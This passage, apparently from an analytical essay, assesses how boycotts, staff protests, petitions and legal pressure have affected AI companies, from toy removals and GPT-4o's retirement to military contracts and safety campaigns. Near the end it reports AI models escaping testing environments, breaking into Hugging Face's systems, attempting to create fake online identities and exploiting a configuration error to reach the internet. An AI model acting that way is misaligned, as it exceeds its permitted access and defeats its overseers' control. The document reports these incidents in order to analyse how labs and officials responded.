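Amazon did not distinguish well between better and worse toys in its removals. The Miko 3, a small robot for children aged five to ten, had improved since PIRG's earlier tests. It protested less often when a child ended a conversation, and parents could switch its chatbot off entirely. Its maker told Newsweek that PIRG's 2026 report had named Miko as the platform with the most consistent safeguards. Amazon removed Miko's toys along with those from the plush cat's maker. A company has less reason to spend money on fixing its product if it loses its largest retailer at the same time as a company that does not fix its own.

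The coalition answers that the danger lies partly in the attachment a child forms with a talking toy, which no filter on sexual or violent content would prevent. The company behind a toy can also change its AI remotely at any time, so a toy that passes a test in November may behave badly in January. Amazon could partly satisfy both sides by requiring regular retests under its approval system and publishing the results.

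Evasion will probably be the harder problem. Many of the listings the coalition examined had "for kids 3+" in the title, while the age setting on the same page was 16 to 18. A trader can delete those words and offer the same bear as a gift for adults. eBay's rule covers only toys designed or advertised for children, and both sites still allow AI companions for adults. The bunny returned after two days when only one listing was at stake, and a ban on the whole category gives traders more reason to relabel their stock. Repeating the coalition's count in the spring, on the same sites and with the same search terms, would show how well the ban has worked.

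### Winning back GPT-4o

Users can also press a company to keep a product that others want it to drop. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and its other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users complained. Some had built their work around the way GPT-4o responded, and others missed its warm, flattering style and had come to treat it as a friend or partner. The next day Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within about a week they could choose it again.

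Users deserve most of the credit for the return of GPT-4o. They asked for it back, OpenAI restored it almost immediately, and Altman admitted that the company had underestimated how much people cared about it. OpenAI also had other reasons to act. GPT-5's launch had gone badly, with a fault that sent many questions to a weaker model, and the company was anxious to calm its customers. The protest was closer to a backlash than a campaign, though users soon gathered under the hashtag #keep4o and started petitions.

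The demand was also very easy to meet, because OpenAI still had the model and was supplying it to developers. It only had to add GPT-4o back to ChatGPT's menu and reserve some computing power. It restored the model only for paying users, which gave some of the protesters a reason to subscribe. Its only lasting commitment was to give plenty of notice before any future removal.

OpenAI kept the promise for six months. On 29 January 2026 it gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates the model's following, because most ChatGPT users had free accounts and could not choose it. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so even 0.1% would be several hundred thousand people. Users protested again, and a petition gathered about 20,000 signatures, but this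 time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

By then, keeping GPT-4o had become a greater legal risk for OpenAI. Less than three weeks after the protest of August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company, and seven more lawsuits followed in November. The plaintiffs blamed the same agreeable manner that the model's defenders were asking OpenAI to preserve. OpenAI attributed the retirement to low use and improvements in its newer models, and did not mention the lawsuits.

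## Boycotts and staff protests over military contracts

Two weeks after OpenAI retired GPT-4o, other ChatGPT users began leaving over a contract with the Pentagon. Campaigners against military work ask a company to give up a customer, usually a government that can put pressure on the company in return. The main evidence from their campaigns is market data, such as downloads and uninstalls, and the terms of the contracts.

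### QuitGPT

QuitGPT began in early 2026 as a boycott over politics. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Donald Trump. They gave the same amount to Leading the Future, a fund that backs politicians friendly to the AI industry. The organisers also objected that ICE had used OpenAI's GPT-4 to screen CVs. OpenAI replied that employees who donate speak for themselves. The boycott was small at first, with about 17,000 pledges when TechRadar published *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

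The ChatGPT boycott grew when the Pentagon clashed with OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude for "all lawful purposes" because that could include mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told every federal agency to phase out Anthropic's technology within six months, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he was labelling the company a risk to national security. Hours later, on Friday 27 February, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified network, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store*. "Cancel ChatGPT" spread across Reddit and X that weekend.

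### What the uninstall figures hide

The most widely repeated figure came from Sensor Tower, a company that estimates app use. Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295% in one day. The same analysis contains several less dramatic figures.

| ChatGPT measure | Change | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls, 28 February | +295% | Day before |
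| US uninstalls, daily average, 28 February to 3 March | +200% | Previous 30 days |
| US downloads, 28 February | −13% | Day before |
| US daily users, 28 February | −13% | Day before |
| US daily users, after the weekend | −2% | Previous week |
| Daily users worldwide, 2 March | +3% | Day before |

A rise of 295% means that almost four times as many Americans deleted the app on that Saturday as on the Friday before. This was an unusual jump, but Lee does not give the number of uninstalls, so it is unclear how many users OpenAI lost.

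The four-day average is easier to interpret. Four days at three times the ordinary rate add eight days' worth of uninstalls to the usual total. That is a noticeable loss, but a popular app can recover from it fairly quickly if the rate then returns to normal.

Comparing a Saturday with a Friday also exaggerates the fall in daily users, since many people use ChatGPT for work or school. The 2% fall from the previous week is a better guide. Lee reports that American visits to ChatGPT's website on Sunday 1 March were 17% lower than a week earlier, but the earlier date Lee gives, 23 February, was a Monday. The weekend probably explains part of that fall, though not all of it, because visits to Claude's website rose by 6% between the same two days.

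Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that Saturday, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. App Store rankings mostly reflect recent downloads, and ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's.

Claude was already rising before the boycott took off. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that it was 42nd in the App Store before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements in early February, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT, and that it had stayed in the top ten since. Lee puts it more than 20 places below the top spot as late as 22 February, so the two accounts conflict on how far it had climbed. Claude's American downloads jumped by 37% on 27 February, as news spread of Anthropic's refusal. Some new users were probably rewarding Anthropic more than punishing OpenAI, much as Goya's supporters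 had bought more of its beans.

### Counting the boycotters

Many reports said that 2.5 million people had stopped using ChatGPT. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* traced the number to the campaign's own website, which said that 2.5 million had "taken action". The organisers estimated this from website signatures, app data and social media shares. Someone who shared a post but kept using ChatGPT could therefore be counted, and someone who both signed and shared could be counted twice.

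OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly users and 50 million paying subscribers around the time of the contract. Even if the organisers' estimate were a count of people who left, the arithmetic would be modest:

- share of weekly users: 2.5 million ÷ 900 million = 0.28%
- share of subscribers, if all 2.5 million had been paying: 2.5 million ÷ 50 million = 5%

The second figure is an upper limit, and the true share must be far lower, because most ChatGPT users have free accounts. At the standard price of $20 a month, losing 5% of subscribers would have cost OpenAI about $50 million a month. At the end of March, the company reported revenue of $2 billion a month and again reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. These figures are too rounded to show a loss of one or two million people, but they rule out a mass departure.

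By June the campaign's website claimed four million "actions", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). *Raving Against the Machine* changed this to four million people cancelling their subscriptions. Also in June, Everything-PR reported 700,000 pledges to cancel. That figure had circulated months earlier, so it may be out of date, but pledges are also a narrower measure than "actions".

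The organisers also pointed out that ChatGPT's market share had fallen from 87% to 65% in a year. The boycott was less than six months old in June, so at least part of that fall happened before it began. A company's share can also fall without it losing any users. If ChatGPT had 87 million users in a market of 100 million, and the market grew to 134 million entirely through its rivals, ChatGPT's share would drop to 65%.

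OpenAI has not published cancellation figures. Monthly subscriber numbers from late 2025 to mid-2026 would show whether QuitGPT noticeably reduced subscriptions, and OpenAI may have to disclose similar figures if it goes public. Tom's Guide reports that the company had confidentially filed initial paperwork for a public offering by June.

### The wording that OpenAI changed

OpenAI did change the contract. The first version let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes and barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Critics pointed out that the government can buy location records, browsing histories and financial details from data brokers, and that the contract did not clearly treat such data as private. On 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI announced new wording that bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal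 data that the government has bought. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, sets out both versions. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

The reason for the change is unusually well documented. After the backlash, Altman approached the Pentagon to rework the deal and told his staff that the rushed announcement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said it had become clear over the weekend that the first wording "left legitimate questions unanswered", TechRadar reports. The Decoder attributes the change to public criticism by OpenAI's employees and to the users who left.

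The case for crediting public criticism as a whole is therefore strong, but the case for crediting QuitGPT is weak, because its organisers objected to the military contract itself and OpenAI kept it. The critics who had pointed to specific gaps in the wording came closest to getting what they wanted. Their request was also easy to grant. A Pentagon official told Axios that the dispute was never about mass surveillance, so the department could accept a ban on something it said it had no plans to do.

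The revised contract still has gaps. Its ban covers "intentional" and "deliberate" surveillance, which leaves it arguable whether the ban applies to Americans' data that the military collects while looking for something else. The Intercept (2026) judged that OpenAI's shifting explanations that week had only raised more questions. The weapons clause did not change. It bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so relaxing them later would not loosen the limit.

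OpenAI's military business has since grown. On 31 August 2026, after months of security testing, the Pentagon added a version of ChatGPT to the tools it allows for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The platform for these tools serves three million military and civilian staff and already offered Google's Gemini (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). QuitGPT's organisers meanwhile turned to politicians. Their *Bleeding the Future* describes a coalition of more than 50 groups that asks candidates to refuse money from Leading the Future, the fund that Brockman supports.

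### Project Maven

The model for staff protests is still the 2018 campaign at Google against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped the Pentagon identify objects in drone video. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018, and in April about 3,000 employees signed an open letter against it. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) treats this as the most prominent success of its period.

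The principles ruled out weapons and any surveillance that breaks international norms, though Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas. It let the Maven contract run out in 2019. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a much larger Pentagon cloud computing contract, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the new principles.

There is strong evidence that staff protests caused Google's decision on Maven. Employees asked the company to cancel the contract and promise not to build technology for war, and they got most of that within about two months. Press reports at the time quoted Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, telling employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. No law or lawsuit required the change. The contract was reportedly worth only about $15 million at first, so Google gave up little immediate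 revenue, although it had hoped for more military work to follow.

The limits lasted less than seven years. In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the list of uses it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Other contractors had long since taken over Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, supplies its main system, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling on that contract to more than $1 billion. The protest kept Google out of the project for several years, but it did not stop the military from using AI to find targets in images.

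### Google's contract of 2026

In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI in classified work for "any lawful government purpose". Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that more than 600 employees had already signed a petition to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, against such a deal.

Some opposition went beyond petitions. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, tried to stop the deal from inside. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he describes lobbying Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, over lunch, writing to the chief executive and drafting a framework that nobody evaluated. Managers had insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon.

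The terms resemble OpenAI's. Google's models are not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", according to the BBC, whose reporting *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026) relays in Chinese. That wording could be read as permitting either use as long as a human supervises it. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with Google's AI. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts under its AI principles and protects staff who raise concerns.

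Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, also resigned that month, over this contract and Google's work for Israel. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using sick leave and holiday. Speaking out put her at legal risk, because Google's employees sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. In early November, after she had gone public, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the promise against people who criticise it after leaving. Breese credits Liguori with helping to force that change, and the timing fits. The change makes future protests less risky but does not affect the contracts.

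### Project Nimbus and Microsoft

Google's work for Israel shows how a contract can weaken a protest before it starts. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal signed in 2021, Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to Israeli public bodies. Breese reports that the terms bar both companies from shutting down the service or denying it to particular parts of the government. An Israeli official reportedly said at the time that this ban applied to shutdowns under boycott pressure. Even if protesters convinced a manager, the manager would have to break the contract to do what they asked.

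Staff have opposed Nimbus since 2021, but the contract continues. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 workers after sit-ins at its offices. The company says that Nimbus is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. But according to Breese, training documents leaked in 2022 described tools for detecting faces and tracking objects that were available to Israeli ministries, including the defence ministry.

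On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered by mass surveillance, on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nine days later Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate and said that its standard terms prohibited such use (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president told staff that it had "ceased and disabled" a set of services to the unit (Smith, in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Because of those terms, Microsoft could present the decision as enforcing a rule that the customer had already accepted.

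Staff had been protesting against Microsoft's work for the Israeli military for more than a year, and a dozen of them had been dismissed or arrested, The New Arab reports. As late as May 2025, Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The company acted only after reporters published specific evidence, so the Guardian's article explains the timing better than the protests do. Some of that evidence came from leaked Microsoft documents, which suggests that employees may also have helped by leaking them. The staff campaign can therefore take partial credit for Microsoft's action.

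Microsoft also conceded much less than protesters demanded. They wanted it to cut all ties with the Israeli military, but it disabled only some storage and AI services for one unit and kept selling cybersecurity to Israel. The Guardian's sources said that the unit had moved its data in early August and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to GeekWire. Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data before losing access and that the cut did no operational damage, Lawfare reports. If both accounts are right, the surveillance continued with another supplier after Microsoft stopped taking part.

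### What staff and customers can threaten

Belfield argued in 2020 that AI workers had unusual bargaining power because demand for their skills far exceeded supply, their products needed constant maintenance, and many of their employers sold to the public and feared bad publicity. In a small British survey he cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers.

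Because their skills are scarce, researchers can also put pressure on institutions that do not employ them. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would stop collaborating with KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed its new centre with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons, though it may never have planned to. The same may be true of the festivals that promised not to scan faces.

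Belfield also warned that the leverage could shrink as universities trained more specialists and as a larger, more varied workforce lost its shared culture. Staff petitions at Google are consistent with that warning, since about 3,000 people signed in 2018 and just over 600 in 2026, while the workforce had roughly doubled. But many other things had changed, including the risk of dismissal and the law that Google's rivals were relying on.

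The most important change was probably that refusing a contract had become riskier. In 2018 Google could leave a small contract and stay on good terms with the government. In 2026 it had just seen the president order agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX, Oracle, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection signed similar contracts that year, so the Pentagon could replace any one company that refused. This leaves staff at a single company with little leverage, and their best chance may be to agree on the same limits across several companies.

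Customers can act faster than staff and at less risk, since they can switch to another chatbot in minutes. But each one spends little, and the Pentagon does not buy less when students cancel their subscriptions. Boycotts put pressure on the company mainly through publicity, as King found with ordinary boycotts. That worked in the first three days, when the story led the news and OpenAI's staff were also complaining, but six months later the Pentagon was adding ChatGPT accounts.

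QuitGPT's organisers suggested moving to Claude, Gemini or Perplexity, but the companies that make Claude and Gemini also did military work. Google, which makes Gemini, signed a classified contract within two months of OpenAI's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had refused particular uses but not military work in general. In 2025 it had agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon, as had OpenAI, Google and xAI.

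### The case for military work

OpenAI mainly argues that the American military needs strong AI models because its potential adversaries are adding AI to their own systems. It also argues that taking part gives it some control. It supplies the models only through the cloud, keeps its own safety filters running, has security-cleared engineers involved and can end the contract if the government breaks the terms. A company that refuses the work can't set any of these safeguards, and a rival that takes it may ask for fewer.

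Palantir's role in Maven supports part of this argument, since the project continued after Google left. But the argument gives companies less reason to accept any particular terms. Anthropic's dispute was about two uses, and Turner argues that a company can work with Western democracies without accepting every demand a government makes. The Pentagon also accepted stricter wording in the new surveillance clause when a supplier asked for it.

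A second argument, made by Pentagon officials, is that in a democracy the department should decide on national security under laws made by elected politicians, and a private company should not dictate to it. Many people who dislike the contracts would accept that principle in other fields, and few would want engineers at a weapons manufacturer to choose a country's wars. The usual reply is that employees who decline to do the work are not claiming to set policy, and that the law on AI surveillance has not caught up with the technology.

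The democratic argument also requires that voters can find out what their government has agreed to. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that secrecy would severely limit people's ability to understand how military AI affects wars (TechRadar). In September 2026 the Intercept published a contract document, obtained through a lawsuit, in which the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates" for military requests (Biddle, 2026, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*). OpenAI said that this was an early draft and that it had rejected the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation hours later, after the Intercept had contacted OpenAI (凤凰网科技, 2026, *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低*). The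 Pentagon later said that the phrase appears in none of its current contracts with OpenAI.

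## Campaigns over how AI companies test and release their strongest models

Some campaigners object to how frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, build and release those models. They fear that a future model could escape its developers' control, or help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. Most of these harms have not happened. Preventing them may require labs to train models more slowly or release them later, which would cost a lab far more than dropping a toy or a camera feature.

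### The letter that asked for a pause

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter to all AI labs. The institute asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. It called on governments to impose the pause if the labs would not agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

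No lab paused. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim about its plans, not announcing a change. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail. In May Google said it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. Musk founded xAI that year, and it released the first version of Grok in November.

Pi and colleagues give the letter their lowest outcome rating, "minimal or unresolved", which they attribute to how broad its demand was. "Minimal" fits better than "unresolved", since the six-month pause it asked for would have ended in September 2023, and every lab was still training then.

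The labs could easily refuse the letter's request because it depended on all of them stopping together. Each could answer that stopping alone would only give a rival the lead, and no single company had to justify its own refusal. Cage-free campaigners avoid this problem by targeting one company at a time.

The letter did better as publicity. Pi and colleagues credit it with spurring discussion of regulation and safety audits throughout 2023. That autumn President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. But ChatGPT had already made AI a political subject, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a separate statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The letter was at most partly responsible for the debate.

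### Hunger strikes and marches

In 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for 30 days to get Anthropic to pause its work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks) until safety measures and regulation were in place. Pi and colleagues found no report of Anthropic ever talking to him. They group the strike with the pause letter and associate such results with a lack of leverage or of harm traceable to the target.

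Two other hunger strikers, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, sat outside Google DeepMind's London office that September. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say that the lab would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did too. DeepMind could make that promise alone, since it would not have to stop unless its rivals did. Both men ended their strikes without getting that promise.

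In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, and he said he thought so. That is close to what the strikers wanted, but the evidence that they influenced him is weak. He spoke four months after the strike, and he was answering a question rather than making a commitment. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), he has also repeatedly called for a global response as AI approaches superhuman ability.

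In February 2026, about 300 people marched past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI, which campaigns for an international halt to the most advanced AI development, organised the march with Pull the Plug, a group more concerned with harm that AI already causes. The march was mainly a way to build political support, since PauseAI wants a treaty, which no company could grant.

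PauseAI's British branch says that attendance at its protests has doubled roughly every seven months, and it hopes to bring a million people to Westminster. At that rate, attendance would take about seven years to grow from 300 to a million. The branch expects that a serious AI accident would draw people to protests much sooner.

### Google's late safety report

PauseAI also ran a much narrower campaign against Google. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other labs signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to report their models' capabilities and risks publicly and to explain whether outsiders such as government safety institutes had helped test them.

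On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. A Google manager said on 3 April that the release was experimental and that a report would follow at the full launch, according to TIME. Days earlier, Google had given the model to all its free users.

Google published a short model card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, 22 days after the release. On 28 April it added 17 pages on particular evaluations, which mentioned outside testers without naming them. According to PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, later reports did not name them either.

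On 30 June PauseAI protested outside Google DeepMind's London office. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* calls it the group's biggest protest up to then. On 29 August the group published a letter from 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, lists its three demands:

1. Define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model.
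2. Publish safety reports on a set timetable for all future releases.
3. Name the government agencies and outside testers involved in each release, with the dates of their tests.

Google replied that it was meeting its commitments. Its timing was somewhat defensible because the promise to report publicly set no deadline, but its silence about government testing was less so, since the pledge covered that directly. Some people who work on AI safety also doubted that release was the right moment to focus on. A deadline tied to release can rush the tests, and a dangerous model may do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

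The letter quickly led to one disclosure. Google had earlier failed to answer a press question about whether it had shared the model with governments. When TIME covered the letter, Google said it had given the model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, and to outside experts including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It also admitted that the institute had received the model only after its release. The case for crediting the letter with this disclosure is strong, although TIME's reporter shares the credit for asking.

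Google came closer to meeting the demands when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. That month it published the model card, which it said held more essential information than earlier ones (Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025)), and a separate report on severe risks, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). The UK institute had early access this time, and Techzine reports that Apollo, Vaultis and Dreadnode carried out independent reviews.

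The campaign deserves partial credit for these changes. Google did much of what the letter asked within three months, but it was also under other pressure. Fortune (2025) had publicised the missing model card in April, well before the protest. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and in September California passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model. Either law might have ended the late reports without the campaign.

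The improvement didn't hold completely. In early 2026 Google released an upgraded version of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode for harder problems, without a new safety report. When critics complained, Google said the upgrade did not trigger its reporting rules, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. Google was still deciding for itself which releases needed a report, which the letter's first demand had been meant to prevent.

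### The Midas Project and published safety policies

The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, asks labs to publish and follow a safety policy that sets out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. The request resembles a cage-free egg pledge, and the group publicly tracks which companies are late.

In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety policy and promised a final version within three months. The Midas Project pointed out in May that the deadline had passed, and reporters picked up the story. xAI published the final policy in August, as the group wanted. But xAI had set the deadline itself, and it had just signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for such a policy. The campaign therefore deserves only some of the credit, and probably a fairly small share.

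Laws now require much of what these campaigns had asked for. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the European code. Because companies' policies are now public, the Midas Project can check whether companies follow them. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI denied this, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026).

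OpenAI had rated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks. The group argued that, under OpenAI's own policy, this rating required safeguards against the model misbehaving, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI replied that a model needed those safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The published policy gave critics something precise to check, but only California's attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

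### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, and its nonprofit board kept control of the business it later set up. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control, which would make it easier to raise money. Safety advocates objected because the board could, in principle, hold back a model that investors wanted to sell.

The opponents appealed to state attorneys general, who supervise charities. A coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic leaders sent California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, a petition accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable obligations to benefit private interests, particularly Microsoft (*A new petition against OpenAI has been filed to the California AG*). In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and Nobel laureates wrote to Bonta and to the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated.

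On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, saying it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. Companies rarely acknowledge their critics so openly, and the decision met one of the opponents' main objections.

The attorneys general remain a serious alternative explanation, because they could have gone to court to block the plan. Both offices were already looking into it before the letters of April 2025. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, was also suing to stop it. Evidence that the petitions shaped the officials' demands would give the campaign a strong claim to credit, but without it the outcome can be only partly attributed to the campaign.

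In October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised plan. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's board and initially held about 26% of its shares. Its safety committee can order the company to halt a release. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, considered the deal inadequate. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reopen the deal, citing evidence from the trial of Musk's lawsuit (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). The campaigners had kept the nonprofit in charge on paper, but it is still uncertain whether the nonprofit will ever overrule the business.

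### What did stop training

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. A letter to OpenAI on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's office (2026) describes how an agent got out through a software vulnerability and reached the internet. Labs soon reported similar cases. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also had models escape during testing, and that the UK institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities.

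OpenAI immediately halted research runs that could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed them one at a time before letting them resume. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

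A second halt came a month later, after OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the incident and also discloses that the company had held back models when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. EconoTimes summarises OpenAI's account in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

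| | Pause letter, 2023 | OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All labs | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| What stops | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| How long | At least six months | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Who checks | Outsiders can verify | The company reports | The company reports |

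OpenAI said it paused in August because of the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "critical" level of cyber ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. It did not mention any campaign. The case for crediting the pause letter or PauseAI is weak, because the pauses were far smaller than either had demanded and each followed a specific fault at OpenAI.

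A demand from state attorneys general fits the August pause better, but probably didn't cause it. On 4 August a coalition of them told OpenAI to stop the testing that had led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If OpenAI's two-week pause was over when the company announced it on 18 August, it must have begun by 4 August. The first halt had come even earlier. The demand may still have influenced how long the largest run stayed on hold.

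When OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical cyber abilities, it applied a written policy and extended its monitoring to all uses of the model with tools. Campaigners may have had some indirect influence on this step through the policy. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, after a year in which the pause letter had been in the news and the British government had asked labs to publish their safety policies before its summit. Nobody has shown that the letter led OpenAI to write the policy.

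Staff concern is a more likely influence than outside protest. A source told Axios that the Hugging Face break-in had started a wider rethink at the labs of how to build larger models safely, and researchers there were worried. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Employees of both companies also attached public statements to the Pacing the Frontier petition. In November Axios reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely.

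Anthropic did not pause training in August, and said on the 14th that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). The risk report also described a stronger model, Model 2, that Anthropic had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release, so withholding it does not necessarily show restraint (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily for coding and other work, so keeping it from customers did not remove the risk inside the company.

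The pauses were expensive for OpenAI, but it could afford them. The company estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors wanted growth. On 1 September it said it would soon release Astra broadly, at first limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

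During the second pause, OpenAI accepted a principle close to the one behind the 2023 letter. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that labs should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The letter had also called for evidence of safety before further training, but with outside experts overseeing the rules, whereas OpenAI was drafting its own guidelines. California sought outside enforcement in November, when it sued OpenAI over at least 80 escapes from testing environments and asked for a court order requiring safeguards.

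### Public pressure, private persuasion or law

People who want safer AI disagree about where to put their effort. PauseAI and the hunger strikers favour public pressure because they think companies racing each other will not slow down unless many people insist. They also think a movement takes years to build, so it must exist before an accident makes politicians receptive. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this view some support. State officials responded within weeks to the break-in at Hugging Face, which had an identifiable victim and culprit. Campaigners in 2023 had no such case to point to.

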